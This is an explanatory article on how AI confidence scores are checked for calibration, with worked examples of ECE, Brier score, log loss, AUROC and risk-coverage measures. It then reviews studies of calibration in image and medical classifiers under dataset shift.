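# Benchmarks for AI confidence scores in writing, image classification and clinical decision support

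## What a confidence score claims and how it is checked

Many AI systems can give a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100% that is meant as the probability that an answer or label is right. For example, an image classifier may label a chest scan "pneumonia" with probability 0.87, and a chatbot may say it is 80% sure of its answer to a medical question when a user asks. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the share of answers that turn out to be right. Meteorologists faced the same problem of checking probabilities in rain forecasts early in the twentieth century, and machine-learning researchers later adopted several of their measures.

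Suppose a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on 50 different days. If it rains on about 40 of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 30, the service was overconfident, and if it rains on 48, it was underconfident. A single day can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated, because even with calibrated 80% forecasts, one day in five should be dry. Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), likewise describe a model's calibration as a property of a set of predictions, never of a single prediction.

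Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, does not measure any of this. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a paper on medical image models, describes two models that make the same diagnosis from the same image and are wrong equally often. One gives high scores even to its mistakes, while the other tends to score its mistakes low. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model helps a hospital decide which cases need another look. The example mixes calibration and discrimination, which a careful check separates because a model can have either without the other. Calibration concerns the size of the scores, while discrimination concerns their order, meaning whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

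### Where the scores come from

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the largest of them usually serves as the confidence score:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The result has the form of a probability. Nothing in the formula makes it match observed frequencies.

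There are more ways to get a confidence score from a language model. These models write text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and ten give 0.35. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. A deeper problem is that the score applies to one particular wording. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same diagnosis and split its probability between them. Tang and Chen make the general point that the probability of a string is not directly the probability of the decision it encodes. Most deployed models also do not expose token probabilities at all, as *How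 do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out.

The obvious way round is to ask the model. Verbalised confidence is a score that a language model states in words or numbers on request, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The stated numbers tend to bunch on a few values, however, which makes it hard to set a fine threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), which tested the open model Qwen3-32B, spreads them out by reading the probabilities that the model gives to the digits of its stated score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simple version. The model has written "0." and is about to write the next digit $d$. The method takes the probability $P(d)$ of each of the ten digits and averages the midpoints of the corresponding ranges:

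$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model gives 60% probability to the digit 8 and 40% to the digit 9, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. Reading the score directly from the text would give 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which digit the model happened to generate. This fix again requires token probabilities.

Consistency-based confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer scores 0.7. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* combines repeated sampling with verbalised confidence by taking the majority answer over four runs (32 for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition) and averaging the verbalised scores of the runs that reached it. Repeated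 sampling multiplies the computation needed, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high score for it.

These signals can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse, and ask evaluators to name the signal they test. Users mostly see only the text, including its hedges and refusals, so good token probabilities are little help to them. When signals are compared, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* requires both scores and the correctness label to refer to the answer the model actually gave. This rules out comparing the token probability of the reference answer with the model's stated confidence in its own answer.

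### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence score. Then

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this directly, because a score such as 0.8137 may occur only once. Testers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, while overconfidence puts points below it and underconfidence puts them above.

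Take a classifier that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and uses only two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 too high |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 too low |
| All (mean 0.78) | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.07 too high |

Its diagram has two points, one well below the diagonal and one slightly above. So the classifier is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones, a combination that Valdenegro-Toro says is quite possible. The notes describe overconfidence as worse because it gives a false sense of security. Underconfidence makes people spend time on cases that the machine could have handled.

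Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. For the classifier, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so its stated confidence differs from its observed accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, uses only the worst bin and is 0.15 here.

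The weighting matters, but a reliability diagram alone does not show it because, as Guo and colleagues warn, the usual plot does not display how many predictions are in each bin. ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, and its value depends on the bins. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the opposite errors partly cancel and ECE falls to 0.07, even though the model is the same. Small samples also bias the estimate, since chance alone will push a perfectly calibrated model's ECE above zero.

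ECE also has a more basic weakness, unrelated to estimation, which is that a low value doesn't by itself show that a model's scores are useful. If a second model gave the same 100 answers but assigned each a confidence of 0.71, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because exactly 71% of the answers are right. But its scores would be useless because they wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use nearly the same case (always 0.7, right 70% of the time) to show that calibration is separate from accuracy.

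### The Brier score, log loss and honest forecasts

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau encountered this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 to 100%, and 7% of those below 20%. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but needed to adjust the probability scale. Brier added that even a good match between forecast and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, because the most useful ones are near 0 and 1 and have to be counted separately.

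The score that now carries Brier's name covers both matters. In its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the worked example, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum over all 100 answers is 21.8, which divided by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.218. Brier summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and gives a range from 0 to 2. Some authors still do this, so readers need to check which formula was used before comparing published Brier scores.

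Log loss, which machine-learning papers also call negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, replaces the square with a logarithm:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99, and infinite at 1. The classifier's log loss is 0.654, and more than half of that comes from its 15 wrong answers at 0.9.

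Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability as he or she sees it. Brier's concern was practical. Weather forecasters under other systems were tempted to work out which forecast would score well instead of which weather was likely. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

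$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Of the 60 answers at the upper level, 75% are right. Stating 0.75 for them would give an average score of 0.1875, compared with 0.21 for the stated 0.9 and 0.25 for 1.0. Scoring by the average absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome would reward exaggeration, though that rule sounds just as reasonable. On the same answers, stating 0.75 would average 0.375, while stating 1.0 would average only 0.25.

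Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish proper scoring rules from strictly proper ones. A rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because on a yes-or-no question reports of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same label and get the same score. Valdenegro-Toro lists accuracy as "not proper", but the definition in the notes requires a unique best report, so the disagreement is about terminology.

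A single Brier score still leaves open what went wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. With $c_k$ for the stated confidence at level $k$, $a_k$ for the accuracy observed there and $\bar a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

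The first name misleads, since a low reliability term is good: it measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far the confidence levels separate better answers from worse ones, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. For the classifier:

- Reliability is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145.
- Resolution is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024.
- Uncertainty is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059.

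And 0.0145 − 0.0024 + 0.2059 = 0.218, as before.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts more briefly than Murphy did, by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The original forecasts score 0.218. Replacing each confidence level with its observed accuracy, here 0.75 or 0.65, gives 0.2035, and forecasting the overall rate every time gives 0.2059. Reliability is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. The method also works for other scores, such as log loss, where miscalibration adds 0.058 to the classifier's score and resolution subtracts 0.006.

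The uninformative constant model has a Brier score of 0.2059, which is better than the classifier's 0.218. The classifier has some information about which answers are good, but its overconfidence worsens its score six times as much as that information improves it. A proper score therefore does not guarantee that the more informative of two models will score better. The classifier beats the constant model only after its scale is corrected, which brings its score to 0.2035.

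### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores achieve 0.5. In medicine, the pair usually consists of a patient with the condition and a patient without it. The classifier's 71 right and 29 wrong answers form 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 630 pairs and the lower score in 390, and the other 1,039 are ties, so AUROC is 0.558. That is barely better than chance, which is consistent with the tiny resolution term.

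AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps its AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too harsh when the task is to pick the tenth of answers with the lowest scores for a person to check, since only the order matters there. Poor ordering is also much harder to fix afterwards than poor calibration.

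Systems that may withhold an answer call for another picture. Such a system answers when its score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, write the two, for a score $s_i$ and an error indicator $e_i$ that is 1 for a wrong answer, in a form equivalent to

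$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau]}.$$

The risk-coverage curve shows risk at every coverage as the threshold moves. With a threshold of 0.7 the classifier answers 60% of the questions with a risk of 0.25; with a threshold of 0.5 it answers all of them with a risk of 0.29. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the simplest formula. Sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the first $i$, and average over $i$:

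$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}, \qquad R_{(i)} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_{(j)}$$

That formula assumes no ties, but almost all of this classifier's answers are tied. If tied answers enter together, as in the version by Zhou and colleagues, its AURC is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.266. If the order within each group is random, the expected value is about 0.260. The natural baseline is random rejection. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that this yields a flat line at the overall error rate, which is 0.29 here.

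AURC depends heavily on errors among the most confident answers. With 100 answers and no ties, the formula of Zhou and colleagues implies that an error on the most confident answer adds 0.052 to AURC, while an error on the least confident adds 0.0001. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this influence excessive and gives a case in which AURC improves although both accuracy and AUROC get worse. The paper proposes replacing AURC with AUGRC, which divides the errors among accepted answers by the total number of cases instead of the number accepted. An error on the most confident answer then adds 0.01.

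The example's two models, and a corrected version of the classifier, compare as follows.

| Scores stated | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.11 | 0.2180 | 0.654 | 0.558 | 0.266 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.266 |
| 0.71 always | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.602 | 0.500 | 0.290 |

ECE does not distinguish the last two rows, and AUROC and AURC do not distinguish the first two.

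### Correcting the scores afterwards

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores with a function fitted on held-out labelled data, and leaves the model itself alone. Temperature scaling is the simplest kind. It divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the scores toward an even split between the labels, and one below 1 pushes them toward certainty. The tester picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change. With $T = 2$, close to the example's best fit of about 1.9, the classifier's 0.9 becomes exactly 0.75, the observed accuracy. But its 0.6 falls to 0.55, further from the 0.65 it should be. ECE drops from 0.11 to 0.04, and a single temperature cannot do much better when a model is overconfident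 at one level and underconfident at another. A single temperature is less prone to overfitting, though. Guo and colleagues, working with image networks of 2017, found that a version with a full matrix of adjustable numbers did badly on tasks with hundreds of labels because it overfitted the small held-out set.

Isotonic regression fits a step function from old scores to new ones, rather than a curve of fixed shape. It minimises squared error under the single condition that a higher old score never maps to a lower new one. In the example, it maps 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.65. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these 100 answers, but the correction was fitted to the same answers, so a fair test needs new data. Because the function can take any non-decreasing shape, the method also needs more examples than temperature scaling. With more than two labels, the usual approach fits one function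 per label, which can change which label scores highest. Guo and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy.

Conformal calibration bounds an error rate instead of trying to make each score a true probability. Suppose a hospital wants a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 held-out cases with known diagnoses, computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis in each case, and sorts the results. The 90th smallest becomes the cut-off. If that value is 0.8, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the method uses only ranks, but poor scores lead to long lists that may not help a doctor. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and it holds only on average over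 patients. The lists for one group of patients can contain the true diagnosis much less than 90% of the time if those for other patients contain it more often.

### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated score earns its keep when somebody has to act on it. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a condition. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost $C_F$, and leaving a sick one untreated is a miss, with cost $C_M$. Both costs count only the harm beyond what the right decision would have brought. Treatment then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Treatment is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)C_F < pC_M$, that is, when

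$$p > t = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

This $t$ is the cost threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, $t$ is 0.1, so a doctor should treat once the probability of disease reaches 10%, which most people would call low. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

The rule assumes that answers given confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. For the classifier, "acting" means using its answer without a human check. Suppose using a wrong answer carries a loss of 4 and checking a right one carries a loss of 1, so that $t$ is 0.8. The 60 answers at 0.9 are used unchecked, and the 15 wrong ones among them produce a loss of 60. Their true rate of 0.75 is below the threshold, and checking all 60 would have produced a loss of only 45, so overconfidence adds 15. Even the constant model does better here, since its confidence of 0.71 sends every answer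 to a person. If the losses are instead 7 and 3, $t$ becomes 0.7. The constant model's answers are then all used unchecked, for a loss of 29 × 7 = 203. The overconfident classifier's top group is used and the rest are checked, for a loss of 15 × 7 + 26 × 3 = 183. Its loss is lower despite its worse Brier score, which amounts to an average over all possible ratios of the two losses, as Gneiting and Raftery explain.

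### What benchmark reports leave out

For each question, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need only a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most benchmarks for language models already provide both, but that their users do not report these measures. They checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Each report gave scores on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included calibration and documented how training on human ratings of answers affects it, but reports on later releases left it out.

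The two researchers say their review is illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. They also slightly overstate how much of the data already exists. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests do record whether each answer is correct, but the confidence score has to come from the model, through saved token probabilities or an extra question. The researchers concede that stated confidence shifts with the wording of the prompt and that no standard wording exists. Still, an extra question per item adds little computation to a benchmark run, and convention explains the lack of calibration results better than difficulty does. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence as they would treat missing training settings. They exempt free-form text for now because, where many different answers are acceptable, researchers have yet to agree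 on what counts as right or on which statement the confidence score is about.

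## Image classifiers on everyday photographs and medical scans

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was much more accurate but badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.165 against 0.049 for LeNet. Part of the reason is that training minimises log loss. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident about them. It also becomes more confident about new images, even though its accuracy on them has stopped improving. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013.

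In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, although earlier reports of overconfident networks had suggested that calibration was getting worse as accuracy improved. Calibration was especially good in networks without convolutions, the small filters that older networks slide across an image. One of these, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Neither network size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration, so the researchers concluded that architecture mattered a great deal.

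### Newer networks and too little confidence

By 2025 the direction of the error had also changed. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They classed ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer and Swin as older designs, and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA as newer. The more accurate networks tended to have higher expected calibration error (ECE). ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038.

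That resembles the 2017 pattern, except that the newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its confidence averaged about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. The study does not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data or training methods that discourage high confidence. Pretraining on a large collection can't be enough by itself to explain the result, because the Vision Transformer was pretrained on essentially the same enlarged version of ImageNet as the three newer networks, and its ECE was less than half of ConvNeXt's.

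Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct as long as the test images come from the same source as the images used for recalibration. Hekler and colleagues set aside a tenth of ImageNet's standard test photographs for recalibration and measured calibration on the rest. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves did better on ImageNet than temperature scaling, although none of the three changed Swin's calibration much.

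The researchers then tested the same networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five used artificial damage of 19 kinds, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The other two consisted of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer pictures collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. This puts one of the six networks, also a ResNet-50, at a disadvantage. As the damage grew stronger, the older networks' ECE rose, as expected, but the newer networks' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes.

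Underconfidence on the original images was offsetting the overconfidence caused by shift. Shift usually lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence, which pushes any network toward overconfidence. Suppose that fog cuts a classifier's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its mean confidence from 77% to 70%. The average gap between them disappears, although the classifier has become much worse. If temperature scaling had first raised mean confidence on clear photographs to 86%, the same seven-point drop in fog would leave confidence at 79%, nine points above accuracy.

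Recalibration failed as this arithmetic predicts. It still lowered ECE for some of the newer networks on ImageNet-V2, but raised their ECE on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised ECE even on ImageNet-V2. It helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer more consistently, and more on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet-A. But the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, even under severe shift, so the result doesn't justify going back to older designs.

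The ranking of models on photographs did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT to four tasks: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that convolutions suit medical images because these are taken in a standard way and the signs of disease are often small local patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

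Recalibration also helped less on three of the four medical tasks than on photographs. On skin lesions, it helped about as much. Temperature scaling and a close relative of it were the most reliable methods, whereas more flexible methods had done best on ImageNet. Small datasets may partly explain this difference. The breast dataset has only 780 images in total, and a flexible function can easily overfit the few that remain for recalibration. But the retinal dataset has 109,309 images, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

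Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on skin images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including black corners and stray lettering. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Since these two designs had withstood damage on ImageNet, they infer that the protection came from training, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images. They still recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use, because it had the lowest ECE on the damaged skin images. That seems a reasonable default, but it is based on only one trained network per design and one damaged medical dataset.

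### New scanners, hospitals and populations

Artificial fog is easy to add to images in controlled amounts, but a hospital is more likely to encounter images from a new scanner. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only shifts that arise in real collections of images.

| Task | Categories | Familiar images | Shifted images |
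|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another image type from the first |
| Disease on chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | 25,000 images from the MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | EyePACS, United States | Collections from France and India |
| Tumours in stained tissue | 2 | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
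| Wildlife in camera-trap photos | 182 | Some locations | Other locations |
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes |
| General objects (Entity30) | 30 | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes |
| Objects in DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from random starting weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large general collections. They also fine-tuned a fifth foundation model, BioMedCLIP, on the four medical tasks. They trained each of the resulting 84 combinations of network and task with five methods, for a total of 420 models. They then compared ten recalibration methods on these models, measuring ECE and the Brier score on both familiar and shifted images. The paper plots most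 effect sizes instead of tabulating them, so its most precise results are counts of datasets.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of the recalibration method used. On shifted images, they beat even networks trained from scratch and then corrected with a method built for shifted data. The advantage was largest in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, so size does not explain the benefit of pretraining. A Vision Transformer that started from the weights of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, was also better calibrated than a network of the same size and design that started from random weights.

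Training methods mattered only without recalibration. Label smoothing trains a network toward a target slightly below certainty, and entropy regularisation penalises it for concentrating its probability on one label. Used together on networks trained from scratch, they gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, they halved ECE compared with standard training. Neither method was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the standard one, which helps hospitals that buy a finished model and can't retrain it.

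Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding unrelated images to the familiar ones in the calibration set surprisingly improved single models' calibration under shift on all eight datasets, including mammograms and stained tissue. They used the same photographs of textures for every task, and the number added was about 10% of the set's size. The idea came from a recent method that sets a separate temperature for each image, but plain temperature scaling with the same textures did at least as well. A statistical test across networks and datasets found no significant differences between recalibration methods once all of them used the textures. Another method designed for shifted data, which measures how unusual an image is, improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it in some combinations on stained tissue and changed it little on several other datasets.

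Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, also improved calibration under shift. Random groups of three trained models did better than their individual members with every recalibration method the researchers used. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging always gave a lower ECE on shifted images than fitting one temperature to the average. On familiar images, fitting one temperature to the average was better for five datasets: Living17, Entity30, mammograms, eye disease and chest X-rays. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models with a temperature fitted to each member.

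### The price on familiar images

A small calculation shows why photographs of textures can help a classifier of chest X-rays. A texture belongs to none of the task's categories, so the researchers gave it a label that spreads the probability evenly, which means 0.5 each when there are two categories. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.9, textures included, and is right on 90% of familiar images. With ten textures for every 100 familiar images, the confidence that fits the mixed set best is

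$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5}{110} \approx 0.864.$$

If accuracy drops to 80% at another hospital, the classifier is overconfident by 0.064 instead of 0.1. But at the first hospital, where it used to be perfectly calibrated, it is now underconfident by 0.036. The textures help at the second hospital because they lower the classifier's confidence, which distribution shift usually leaves too high, and not because they contain any information about that hospital.

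In this example the gain at one hospital equals the loss at the other. When scores differ in size, the gain can exceed the loss. A temperature of about 1.19, which lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.864, lowers a score of 0.7 by 0.029 but a score of 0.99 by only 0.011. If most familiar images get scores near 1, their scores fall only slightly. This may be why, among fine-tuned foundation models, temperature scaling with textures had the best average calibration across familiar and shifted images on six of the eight datasets.

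Ensembles also lower confidence, but more selectively. If two networks give "tumour" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.3, the average is 0.7. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, where overconfidence is worst, so averaging lowers confidence most on those images. Fitting a temperature to the average on familiar images raises confidence again and partly undoes this, which would explain why the order of the steps matters. Textures lower confidence as well, so using them with ensembles can lower it too far, which would explain why they stop being useful there. When Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two, calibration under shift often got worse, for example on eye disease, mammograms and stained tissue, and calibration on familiar images worsened even more.

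The trade-off appeared on five of the eight datasets. It also affected the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which gave the best uncorrected scores under shift among fine-tuned foundation models on six datasets but worsened calibration on familiar images on three of those six. A clinic that will keep its scanner and patient population therefore has little reason to add textures, but a company that sells one model to many hospitals has good reason to. However, tuning the amount requires labelled images from the new hospitals, and a company that had those would do better to recalibrate on them directly.

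### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that networks with lower confidence on familiar images tend to be better calibrated after a shift. In the ImageNet tests, the newer networks had this lower confidence. In the other study, the researchers produced it deliberately through training, textures or averaging. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration removed the lower confidence, and Roschewitz and colleagues found the same when they fitted the temperature after averaging.

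Hekler and colleagues warn that recalibration can do harm under severe shift, while Roschewitz and colleagues recommend it even for fine-tuned foundation models. This apparent conflict is probably mostly due to how confident the networks were before recalibration. ConvNeXt was underconfident on familiar photographs, so recalibration raised its confidence, which was the wrong direction for shifted images. The networks that Roschewitz and colleagues tested benefited under shift from every measure that lowered confidence, which suggests that they were overconfident there to begin with. The recipe they recommend for single models also includes textures, which Hekler and colleagues did not try. It is worth checking a fitted temperature before relying on it, because a value above 1 lowers confidence and will usually help after a shift as well, while a value below 1 raises confidence and may do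 harm.

The conflict looks larger than it is because the two papers use "foundation model" differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* applies the term to ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT in its abstract and describes them as underconfident on familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues use it for models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which they found better calibrated on familiar images than networks trained from scratch. Their own ConvNeXt is a small version trained from scratch. Both findings can be true because they concern different networks and different comparisons.

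It is harder to tell whether architecture or pretraining matters more. Hekler and colleagues argue that architecture may matter more under shift than any correction afterwards, but their skin-lesion results suggest that pretraining matters more. The second study makes a cleaner comparison because it keeps size and design constant and changes only the starting weights. The pretrained networks did better. This does not contradict the finding that convolutional networks do better on medical images, because all four networks compared for that finding were pretrained.

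### Medical benchmarks from 2026

Several benchmarks published in 2026 extend these tests to newer medical models. The broadest, *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), covers vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. These models classify a scan by comparing it with short texts, one for each possible diagnosis, and choosing the closest match. The benchmark includes four versions of CLIP, a general model, and four medical models (PLIP, QuiltNet, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP). The tasks use photographs of the retina, tissue slides and chest X-rays from nine datasets. The main experiments use 16 labelled images per category to adapt each model by prompt tuning, which adjusts the numerical form of the text but not the model itself.

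With plain prompt tuning, ECE was higher on shifted data than on familiar data in all twelve combinations of model and image type, averaging 0.195 against 0.067. QuiltNet's accuracy on tissue slides fell from 87% to 46% while its ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.282. MedCLIP's ECE rose from 0.240 to 0.290 on the second X-ray dataset even though its accuracy improved from 66% to 79%. BioMedCLIP, which had far broader medical pretraining, had ECEs of 0.078 and 0.090 on the same X-ray datasets. Medical models were generally better calibrated than the general CLIP models, but MedCLIP's results show that a medical model can still be poorly calibrated.

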